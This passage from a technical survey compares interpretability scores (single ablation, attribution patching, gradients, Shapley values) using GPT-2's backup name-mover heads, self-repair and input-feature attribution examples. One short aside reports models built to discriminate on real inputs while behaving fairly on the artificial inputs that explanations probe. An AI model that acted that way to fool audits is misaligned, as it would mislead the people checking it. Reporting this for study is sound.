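Exact measurements of some components can also improve the estimates for the rest. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, with 256 exact measurements in each layer they studied. They used some of these on a sample that covered both small and large estimates, and the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. Because errors on a given prompt tend to have the same sign, they added the sample's median error to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. This lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates.

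The median error used for the correction has to come from a representative sample of neurons. When it came from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the average error in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in heads' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B.

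The correction could only slightly improve the top of the ranking in Gemma-2-9B, because checking the largest estimates already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

### Depth bias in projections and gradients

Some reports that attribution favors late layers are based on direct projection, not gradient scores. Direct projection multiplies a component's output by the weights that turn the model's final state into the model's output. It therefore measures only the component's direct contribution, while a gradient also includes its effects through later layers. An early head that affects the model's output only through later heads can have a direct projection of zero.

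*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) applied a direct projection to a newly trained model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. The projection gave the later half of the network about twice as much credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 highest-scoring components changed 32% of predictions when they came from the later half and 29% when they came from the earlier half. This suggests that the projection over-credits late layers in that model, though Oskin notes that models from other developers don't always show this pattern. The test also counts only changed predictions, so it misses damage that doesn't change the most likely word.

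Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found a sharper disagreement in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human preferences. The importance score was also a direct projection, in this case onto the weights that produce the reward. Nadaf compared it with activation patching for the 64 attention and feed-forward layers of two 2024 models. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

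The top three layers for a helpfulness example in Skywork-Reward show the difference. Layers are numbered from 0 to 31, and effects are in units of reward.

| Rank | Direct projection | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed-forward layer 31 (5.6) | Feed-forward layer 0 (30.3) |
| 2 | Feed-forward layer 30 (1.9) | Feed-forward layer 1 (11.5) |
| 3 | Feed-forward layer 29 (0.9) | Attention layer 0 (6.1) |

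Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy, arguing that other paths can replace a late layer but nothing downstream can replace an early one. The patching method may also have contributed, because it swapped a layer's activations at every word between a preferred and a rejected answer. A swap in layer 0 therefore changes the information that all later layers receive. The resulting effect of 30.3 is almost five times the average reward gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected answers on helpfulness, so the swap probably put the model in a state that neither answer would produce.

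The correlations are also uncertain because each average covers only three pairs of answers, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The individual values ranged from −0.445 to 0.125. Nadaf did not test attribution patching, so these results don't show that gradients fail in reward models. Gradients might do better on early layers because they include the indirect paths that the projection leaves out.

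Studies of gradient scores have not found a consistent depth bias. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, attribution patching underestimated effects more in later layers under some perturbations, the opposite of what Oskin found for direct projection. Zhang and Wang found the largest errors in layers 11 to 15 of 24 in Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task. In GPT-2 small, the curvature changed most abruptly in the first layer and became steadily smoother toward the last, but Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend. A depth correction fitted to one model could therefore make another model's scores less accurate.

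## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 and importance hidden by redundancy

The best-documented example of attention heads compensating for one another's loss comes from GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. In this task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct answer is "Mary".

### The name movers and their backups

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the answer to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads in the earlier layers respond to the repeated "John", and others use this signal to steer later heads' attention away from that name. Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its score.

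Wang and colleagues measured performance by the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. This margin averaged 3.56. To look for heads they had missed, they replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages from sentences about unrelated people. The margin fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before now wrote "Mary" to the output.

Wang and colleagues labeled eight of these heads backup name movers: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9. They used the label loosely, for heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect of more than 2% after the removal, and they call this selection arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names, one favors the wrong name, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training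 had produced the redundancy, but they didn't test this.

### Two small games

The first game rescales the earlier example of two duplicates and a third component. A or B alone is enough for a value of 1, and C always adds 0.1. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and the single-ablation effects are 0, 0 and 0.1. A and B tie for first place by Shapley value and for last place by single-ablation effect, so Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings is −1, and it would still be −1 if C added only 0.001.

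*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same argument about redundant representations in BERT-like models. It goes too far in stating that single-ablation effects are never Shapley values except in a degenerate case, because the two are equal whenever the components' contributions are additive.

A backup is often weaker than the component it replaces. Suppose A alone gives 1, B alone gives 0.6, and both together give 1. The Shapley values are (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 for A and (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3 for B. The single-ablation effects are 0.4 and 0. Both scores rank A above B, so the rank correlation is 1, even though single ablation gives A only a little more than half its Shapley value and B none of its. If we add a component C that always contributes 0.1, C ranks above B by single ablation but below B by Shapley value, and the correlation drops to 0.5.

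A fixed threshold makes this error worse. *HydraHead* (2026) counts a head of Qwen3-1.7B as critical if ablating it changes the score on a retrieval test by at least 0.01, and warns that backups can make this change understate the head's true role. In the game above, B would fall below any such threshold.

### Why the gradient misses the same heads

We can turn the game in which A or B is enough into a formula. If the two components have strengths a and b between 0 and 1, let the output be

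a + (1 − a) · b

so that B supplies whatever A leaves out. The derivative is 1 − b with respect to a, and 1 − a with respect to b. In the intact network both strengths are 1, so both derivatives are zero.

This differs from the saturation and cancellation errors that *AtP* tries to correct. The output is linear in each strength when the other is fixed, so the gradient exactly predicts the single-ablation effect, which is zero. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove more generally that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network, so no score based only on these quantities can tell them apart.

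Gradients taken in other states of the network can still reveal the backup. If we raise both strengths together from 0 to 1, each derivative falls from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5, which is the Shapley value. But if we vary only B and leave A at full strength, B's derivative is zero along the whole path. Integrated gradients can therefore detect a backup only if the path also weakens the component being backed up.

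### Finding backups by removing the main heads

Gong and colleagues tested in July 2026 how well different scores find the eight documented backups. Their own method, conditional co-ablation, removes the three name movers together and asks which of the other 141 heads become more important:

score of head u = effect of ablating u with the name movers removed − effect of ablating u in the intact network

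The effect is how much the model's whole distribution over next words changes. Ablating a head here means setting its output to zero. The test was repeated on four samples of 96 prompts. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Score | Intact network | Name movers removed | Increase from intact to removed |
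|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of one head | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.94 (conditional co-ablation) |
| Attribution patching | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| AtP* | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Integrated-gradient variant | 0.58 | not given | not given |

Gradients find the backups nearly as well as ablations do if both methods compare the same two states. The integrated-gradient variant probably did poorly because Gong and colleagues scaled one layer at a time. The name movers are in two layers, so at least one name mover was always at full strength.

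The method requires knowing in advance which heads are the name movers. The scores from the intact network did not use this information, so the fairest comparison for 0.94 is with the middle column. Gong and colleagues used the backup labels only to evaluate the rankings. Supplying just one name mover was enough to reach 0.94, but adding four irrelevant heads to the correct three lowered the result to 0.74. Sets of three wrong heads whose removal did similar damage gave about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

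The 0.94 is less impressive than it looks because all eight backups are in the last three layers, so a score that ranked every head in those layers above all the others would reach 0.91. Within those layers, conditional co-ablation still reached 0.91, while single ablation reached 0.69. Four of the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest were documented backups. When Gong and colleagues replaced outputs with their averages instead of zeros, single ablation rose to 0.75 and conditional co-ablation to 0.97.

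The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers, which the method also does. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second reference set of five heads using only attention patterns and contributions in the intact network. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.98 at finding these heads, compared with 0.44 for single ablation.

Conditional co-ablation's advantage over gradient scores is less clear in other models, for which no one has documented the backups. In eight of them, Gong and colleagues removed the four main heads for continuing a repeated sequence, along with ten others chosen by one of the scores. They compared the damage with that from removing the same four heads and ten random ones. Averaged over model families, it was 6.7 times as great for conditional co-ablation, 6.6 for attribution patching and 6.9 for AtP*. This test rewards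 finding any important head, dormant or not, so it is weak evidence about backups in particular.

Conditional co-ablation takes 283 evaluations on GPT-2 small, about as many as two sampled orderings for a Shapley estimate. Reliable Shapley values would take far more, but conditional co-ablation requires already knowing the main heads. A Shapley estimate doesn't, because some of the coalitions it samples leave out the name movers.

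### Whether backups switch on

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it as a head's direct contribution to the right word's score minus the drop in that score when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. They attributed perhaps 30% of it to the model's normalization step, which amplifies the remaining signals when a head's output is removed. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain all of it.

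Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued in October that there is one main explanation. In their view, nothing switches on. The compensating components already respond to the main component in the intact network, and ablation merely exposes that fixed coupling. To test this, they varied the main component's signal gradually. A signal strength λ of 1 is the intact state, 0 removes the information about which answer is right, and −1 substitutes the signal for the opposite answer. They propose that a later component's contribution follows a straight line:

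contribution = own + γ · λ

where "own" and γ are constants. Suppose that a head has an own contribution of 0.10 and a γ of −0.08. It contributes 0.02 in the intact network and 0.10 when the main signal is gone. It seems to wake up, but its response to the main component has not changed. A head that truly switched on would stay flat until the signal became weak enough and then rise.

In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components had a measurable slope. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

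McDougall, Conmy and colleagues had already explained head 10.7 in *Copy Suppression* (2023). They found that it lowers the score of a word that earlier components predict and that has already appeared in the text. Without the name movers, "Mary" is no longer a strong prediction, so the head suppresses it less. They attributed 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative name movers. Gong and colleagues' measurements also show that much of the compensation comes from outside the backup group. After they removed the name movers, the direct contributions of the eight backups rose by 1.11 in total, and those of the remaining heads rose by 1.16.

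The evidence is weaker for the backup heads themselves. Only four of the eight documented backups followed the law, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable coupling, and heads 9.0 and 9.7 could not respond because they are in the same layer as the varied name movers. Yet Gong and colleagues found that head 10.6's direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, when all three name movers were removed. The experiments are not directly comparable, since Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover free and exchanged signals instead of deleting them. Still, their law does not account for the increase in head 10.6's contribution.

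Other results from Gong and colleagues do support a gradual response. They weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much the margin fell when they also ablated a backup. The average drop grew almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

Ablation doesn't change a network's weights, so the backup heads' response must come from some fixed coupling. There is fairly good evidence for the more informative claim that the response is gradual, but it's less clear that one mechanism explains everything. McDougall and colleagues found that when the name movers copy a name, head 10.7 attends to it more and backup heads attend to it less.

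The difference also affects how much credit these heads should get. Suppose that A adds 1 to the right answer's score and N subtracts 0.7 whenever A is present. A alone gives 1, N alone gives 0, and both together give 0.3. The single-ablation effects are 0.3 for A and −0.7 for N, and the Shapley values are 0.65 and −0.35. Single ablation underrates A here, as it did when A had a backup, but N has a negative Shapley value instead of a backup's positive one. That negative value applies only to this task, and McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 improves the model's predictions across ordinary text.

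### How much credit a dormant head should get

Gong and colleagues' measurements are enough to calculate Shapley values for a two-player game, although they did not do so themselves. One player is the group of three name movers, the other is the group of eight backups, and all other heads stay intact.

| Groups left intact | Margin |
|---|---|
| Both | 2.57 |
| Name movers only | 2.27 |
| Backups only | 2.29 |
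| Neither | 1.27 |

The name movers add 0.28 when the backups are present and 1.00 when they are absent, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.64. The backups add 0.30 when the name movers are present and 1.02 when they are absent, so their Shapley value is 0.66. Ablating each group on its own gives effects of 0.28 for the name movers and 0.30 for the backups, which together account for less than half of the joint effect of 1.30.

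Both importance scores are about the same for the two groups. In the intact network, however, the name movers contribute 2.52 directly to the margin and the backups contribute 0.57. The scores don't reflect this difference because they depend only on the coalition values. If either of two heads can supply an answer, those values are the same whether one head supplies all of it or the two share it when both are present.

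The Shapley value measures what a dormant head could contribute, on average, when other components are missing. In a random ordering, a backup head is restored before all three name movers a quarter of the time, and most of its Shapley value comes from those orderings. Single ablation measures what the intact network would lose without the head. To find how much the head contributes in normal operation, one has to measure its output and trace where it goes.

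Single ablation is still the right score for deciding whether to remove a single head, but a head's potential contribution matters more when the goal is to eliminate a behavior. Removing the three name movers leaves about nine-tenths of the margin, so a researcher who relied on the intact network's circuit could wrongly conclude that the behavior was gone. A gradient score that ranks backups near the bottom would be accurate for removing one head but seriously misleading for eliminating the behavior.

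Wang and colleagues argue that an explanation of the model should include the backup heads. They give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits, either of which is enough to reproduce its behavior. Describing only one would leave out half of the mechanism. They therefore require a circuit to keep matching the model after the same heads are removed from both. Their own circuit, with its eight backups, passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the circuit's margin differed from the model's by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. GPT-2 small therefore probably has more redundancy on this task than the eight documented heads account for.

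## Cases in which the Shapley value is a doubtful standard

The theorem that makes the Shapley value unique assumes a given game, but a trained network doesn't determine which game to use. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes how researchers have arrived at several different Shapley values for the input features of the same model, partly because they switch features off in different ways. The same problem arises for components, and some choices of game can reverse a ranking.

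### What replaces an ablated component

Suppose a network's output is the sum of the outputs of two units, K and V. K always outputs 5, and V outputs −1 or 1 with equal probability. If we measure performance by squared error, as in the four-unit network, zero ablation gives K a Shapley value of 25 and V a value of 1. Mean ablation gives K a value of 0, because replacing K's output with its mean changes nothing, and V a value of 1.

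Both results are correct, but they measure different things. K supplies most of the output but carries no information about the input. Deleting K alone increases the squared error by 25, but deleting it and adding 5 to the output's bias term leaves the error unchanged. Mean ablation is therefore the better guide for pruning when biases can be adjusted, and for finding where the network processes its input.

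The mean can also be a bad replacement. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest, and the next layer treats anything above 0.5 as a signal. The unit's mean is 1, so mean ablation sends a false signal on 90% of inputs. Zero ablation causes an error only on the other 10%, where it removes a true signal.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first kind of damage spoofing and the second kind deletion. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which either makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. Deletion removes the information about the input that the component passed to later layers. Li and Janson want to measure only deletion, so they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, which they find by gradient descent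 starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. In the example with K and V, the best constants are the means, 5 and 0.

One study compared several kinds of ablation on the attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. The standard for comparison was counterfactual ablation, which replaces each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

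| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this effect (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.59 | 11% |
| Mean | 0.83 | 33% |
| Output on another random input | 0.83 | 18% |
| Best constant | 0.91 | 100% |

For the median component, about 90% of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing. The rank correlation of 0.59 is about as low as the one between attribution patching and activation patching in Llama-3.1-70B, so changing the replacement can change a ranking about as much as using a gradient instead of an ablation.

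I would hesitate to call the best constant a complete solution for Shapley values.

The constant that does the least damage when every other component is intact may not do the least when some are missing, so an exact calculation would need a new optimization for every coalition. Li and Janson also measure damage as distance from the intact model's predictions. No component can count as harmful by that measure, so it can't be used for repair. Scoring against the correct answers avoids this problem.

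Ahmad and colleagues reached a related conclusion from their work on self-repair. On their scale of signal strength, 1 is the intact state and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer, and the strength that zero or mean ablation produces depends on the data. Suppose a unit outputs 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false counterpart, so that the neutral value is 5. Setting the unit to zero gives a strength of −5 on the true statement, which is the opposite signal at five times its natural size, and a strength of 5 on the false statement, which amplifies the correct signal. Both are far outside the range from −1 to 1 in which the network's responses followed straight lines. Setting the unit to the midpoint of its two outputs avoids this but requires matched pairs of prompts.

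### Dividing the network differently

If A and B can each do a job alone, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If we split B into two copies that are each sufficient, there are three equal players and A's value falls to 1/3, although the network computes the same thing. If we instead split B into two halves that are both needed, A's value rises to 2/3, because A completes the job unless both halves were restored first.

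*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives the first effect for input features. With only two features, A and B, A's value is half of what A adds alone plus half of what it adds after B. Adding C, a duplicate of B, changes these weights to one third and two thirds. In the paper's example, a fairness audit, B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless one that always matches it. Whether the auditor counts C as a separate feature changes the scores of both A and B.

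The effect can be large when a ranking mixes components of different sizes. Suppose a feed-forward layer and an attention layer with 12 heads can each do a job alone. If the players are whole layers, the feed-forward layer has a Shapley value of 1/2. If each head is a separate player, the feed-forward layer's value is 1/13 when any one head is enough and 12/13 when all 12 are needed.

This is less arbitrary than it looks, because a finer division also changes which removals the average covers. If heads can go missing one at a time, a layer whose heads can replace each other is more robust than one that needs all 12. But a researcher who has no reason to prefer one division should compute Shapley values under both. The Owen value, a compromise from game theory, keeps the members of a group next to each other in every ordering. If B's copies form a group, A gets 1/2 again and each copy gets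 1/4, but the researcher still has to choose the groups.

Kumar and colleagues discuss another remedy, averaging only over orderings in which causes come before their effects. They object that the scores then depend on how much one knows about the causes. That objection is weaker for a neural network, because the order of its layers is known. But if two components do the same job, restoring early layers first would give all the credit to the earlier one. The reference would then have a depth bias of its own, which is a problem for a researcher using it to test a gradient score for depth bias.

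Unlike A's Shapley value, the effect of removing A alone doesn't depend on how we divide the rest of the network, and neither does A's gradient. So a gradient score's apparent bias against A can grow or shrink depending on how the researcher divides B.

### States the network never encountered in training

Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three input features, the third of which is always the product of the first two. Computing Shapley values usually involves running the model on combinations such as 2, 3 and −1, which can't occur in real data. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, yet its outputs on them affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the resulting explanations look fair.

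Ablated networks raise a similar problem. Half of the weight in the Shapley average falls on coalitions that are missing about half or more of the other components. Suppose nine components each add one point to the network's score, and a tenth component, G, does nothing as long as at least five of the nine are intact. With fewer than five, G's output disrupts the later layers and lowers the score by four points. G's Shapley value is −2, so someone using Shapley values to repair the network would switch G off first, which would not improve the full network's score.

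This objection is weaker for components than for input features. Nobody can give a loan applicant an impossible combination of age and work history, but a researcher can remove half of a network's heads and run what is left. The measured performance is that of a usable network, which someone pruning the model may well adopt. Later layers recompute their outputs from the altered signal, so the ablated network still performs a working computation, though an unusual one. A network trained with dropout on whole components has also run in many such states during training. The objection still applies when the aim is to explain the intact network, because G's behavior in a badly damaged network is then irrelevant.

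One can check for this without running the network again by averaging each component's marginal contributions in the sampled orderings separately for each coalition size. In the example, G's average would be −4 with up to four other components intact and 0 with five or more. With many components, each size will have few samples, so it makes sense to group neighboring sizes.

### Changing the weights of coalition sizes

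If large coalitions are more relevant than small ones, one can give them more weight. Let Δₛ(i) be component i's average marginal contribution to coalitions of s other components. A weighted value is then

Σ over s from 0 to n − 1 of wₛ · Δₛ(i)

where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The Shapley value sets every weight to 1/n, and single ablation puts all the weight on s = n − 1. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every coalition the same weight, so most of the weight falls on sizes near the middle. All of these satisfy symmetry, the null-player condition and additivity, but only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency for every game.

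The Shapley value averages over every probability t in Owen's integral, while the Banzhaf value uses only t = 0.5. The table shows this difference for the earlier game of 64 components. In that game, a chain of five components adds 10 points only when all five are present, and a loner always adds 3. A pair of duplicates adds 10 if at least one of them is present, and a group of five duplicates adds 20 on the same condition.

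| Component | Single ablation (t = 1) | t = 0.95 | Banzhaf value (t = 0.5) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the chain | 10 | 8.1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Loner | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One of two duplicates | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| One of five duplicates | 0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 4 |

Each of the two duplicates is worth 10(1 − t), so it ranks above the loner only when t is below 0.7. Whether a gradient score underrates a duplicate therefore depends on whether we care about networks with more or less than 70% of their components. The column for t = 0.95 roughly matches the ablations that Shah and colleagues used for ResNet-50.

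The Banzhaf value is a poor choice for large networks that fail when a small share of their components is removed. With 144 attention heads, about 95% of its weight falls on coalitions with 60 to 83 of the other 143 heads. In Inception-v3, where removing a random 10% of the filters destroys performance, practically every coalition it covers would be a broken network. All the Banzhaf values would be close to zero, and sampling noise would determine the ranking.

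Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, choose the weights from data. They argue that ranking doesn't require efficiency, since multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. In one simulation, they used a linear model with 100 input features whose pairwise correlations were 0.6. They added the features in ranked order and summed the prediction error that remained after each addition. The total was 1.65 for the Shapley value, 1.49 for the effect of removing one feature from the full set, and 0.77 for the best of a set of weightings. The effect of removing one feature gave a better order than the Shapley value but was harder to estimate, with a relative error of 9.2 compared with 6.2.

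The comparison favors the learned weights, because Kwon and Zou chose them to minimize the same error they report. Choosing weights this way is reasonable for someone who knows what the ranking is for, but it is risky in a test for bias, since a researcher could move the weights toward t = 1 until a gradient score looked unbiased. The researcher should choose the weights to suit the ranking's purpose and fix them before looking at the gradient scores.

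### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values for input features more directly in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, with no feature that can be dropped without losing that guarantee. They look for classifiers in which Shapley values contradict relevance.

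One of the clearest cases is in Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. The classifier has four binary features. It outputs 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly one of the first three features is 0. Otherwise it outputs 0. The input to explain is 1, 1, 1, 1, which gives the output 0. Fixing the first three features at 1 guarantees this output whatever the value of feature 4, and no other minimal set of features does. So features 1 to 3 are relevant and feature 4 is irrelevant.

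The value of a coalition is the average output when its features keep their values and the others are random. The last column is what feature 4 adds.

| How many of features 1 to 3 are fixed | Average output, feature 4 random | Average output, feature 4 fixed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a weight of 1/4, so feature 4's Shapley value is 0.17, and the other three features have −0.12 each. Feature 4 is irrelevant, yet its score is the largest in magnitude, and the positive sign wrongly suggests that it pushed the output toward 1.

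Huang and Marques-Silva proved that such classifiers exist for every number of features from four up. The proof doesn't show how common they are. With four features, it guarantees only that at least one of the 65,536 possible functions gives an irrelevant feature a higher score than a relevant one. However, they describe this bound as loose and report from a search of small functions that such problems are not uncommon. In a follow-up, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) extended the argument to features and outputs with more than two values.

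One defense of the Shapley value is that the two measures capture different properties. Feature 4 is not a null player, since learning that it is 1 doubles the expected output in three of the four rows, and the Shapley value measures that effect correctly. Huang and Marques-Silva respond that people read these scores as a feature's influence on the actual prediction, and that an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep or change that prediction. This is a fair criticism of how people use the scores, but it doesn't show an error in the Shapley value.

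The best published reply comes from the critics. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, trace the problem to the value function and keep the Shapley value. They replace the standard game with one in which a coalition is worth 1 if its features' values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the classifier above, this gives features 1 to 3 a value of 1/3 each and feature 4 a value of 0. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) take the same position in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) treats the standard game as one of several and suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value.

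The table would be the same if the four features were hidden units and ablation replaced a unit's output with its value on a random input. But the score of 0.17 would then correctly describe experiments that someone can run, because restoring unit 4 to a network in which a random set of the others is intact raises the output by that much on average. Ablating unit 4 alone shows whether it matters in the intact network. The effect is 0, compared with −0.5 for each of the other three, so single ablation agrees with relevance here.

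Single ablation doesn't always agree with relevance. When components A and B can each do a job alone, each is a minimal sufficient set and therefore relevant, but ablating either one by itself has no effect. Someone who accepts relevance as the standard would prefer single ablation for this classifier and the Shapley value for backup heads.

### Whether the axioms fit the purpose

Kumar and colleagues object more broadly that the axioms describe a fair division of a payoff, while people want explanations for other reasons, such as contesting a decision or getting a better one next time. They single out additivity, which game theorists have described as mathematically convenient rather than obviously right. Without additivity, one could give an equal share to every feature that isn't a null player and still satisfy the other axioms.

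One published example of the Shapley value going wrong is a model that multiplies its features. If the features are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With values of 2, 3 and 10, the output is 60 and each feature gets 20. For network components, equal shares seem right to me if the question is about removal, because replacing any of the three with its mean of zero reduces the output to zero. They are wrong if the question is about small changes, because adding 1 to the component with value 2 raises the output by 30, while adding 1 to the component with value 10 raises it by only 6.

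In a second example, someone's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 with a variance of 1. At x = 1 the score is 2 and the average score is 0, so x has a Shapley value of 2. This might encourage the person to raise x further, which would lower the score. Researchers who steer a model by amplifying a component's output could make the same mistake, because a high Shapley value means that the component's presence helps, but amplifying its output may not help further.

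Kumar and colleagues also draw on research showing that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that didn't happen. The implicit contrast in a Shapley explanation is the average output, which may not correspond to any real case. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) addresses this by letting the user choose the comparison group, for instance people of similar age and income. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) compares an input with similar inputs that the model decided differently, and reports that this better identifies the features whose change would alter the decision. Researchers who patch activations from a second prompt already choose the contrast. When names are exchanged between the two prompts, the fully ablated network behaves much like the original network on the second prompt, so the contrast is a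 real case.

A stronger objection is that Shapley values combine necessity and sufficiency in one number. Suppose a beetle grows long wings only in certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. People tend to cite the temperature as the cause because it is necessary, while neither mutation is. The Shapley values, 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, also rank the temperature first, but they don't separate necessity from sufficiency. Single ablation, which measures only necessity, gives 1, 0 and 0. For a circuit with backup heads, it is more informative to report what each head does alone and what the network loses without it than to report only an average of these and the head's effects when some of the other heads are present.

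One dispute about Shapley values for input features does not arise for components. When two features are correlated, some definitions of the Shapley value give credit to a feature the model never uses, because it helps predict one the model does use. Kumar and colleagues show that both allowing this and avoiding it cause problems. Ablation changes a component's output and lets that change carry through the rest of the network, so a component with no effect on the model's output gets zero, however closely it correlates with one that matters.

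### Bias relative to a stated game

When a gradient score and Shapley values disagree, the score is biased relative to a particular game. The researcher has to specify that game by stating the components, what replaces an absent component, the performance metric and the weights of the coalition sizes. In the example with K and V, the average magnitude of activation times the output's gradient is 5 for K and 1 for V. This ranking is correct relative to zero ablation but overrates constant units relative to mean ablation.

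In the hidden-unit version of the four-feature classifier, a gradient score that estimated single ablation perfectly would rank unit 4 last by absolute value, while the Shapley values rank it first, giving a rank correlation of −1. With signs kept, the correlation is 1, because unit 4 has the highest value in both lists. Calling the score biased against unit 4 would be correct for the Shapley game, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know what the intact network does.

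Measuring single-ablation effects for at least some of the components helps distinguish these situations. If the gradient score differs from the single-ablation effect it is meant to estimate, with the same replacement and metric, the estimate is wrong regardless of how coalitions are weighted. For example, attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small by a factor of 4.4. If the gradient score matches single ablation and only the Shapley values differ, the gap comes from interactions, and whether to correct for it depends on which components might be missing together. A bias that keeps its direction under two replacements, two divisions of the network and several weightings is much stronger evidence against a score than one that appears in a single game.
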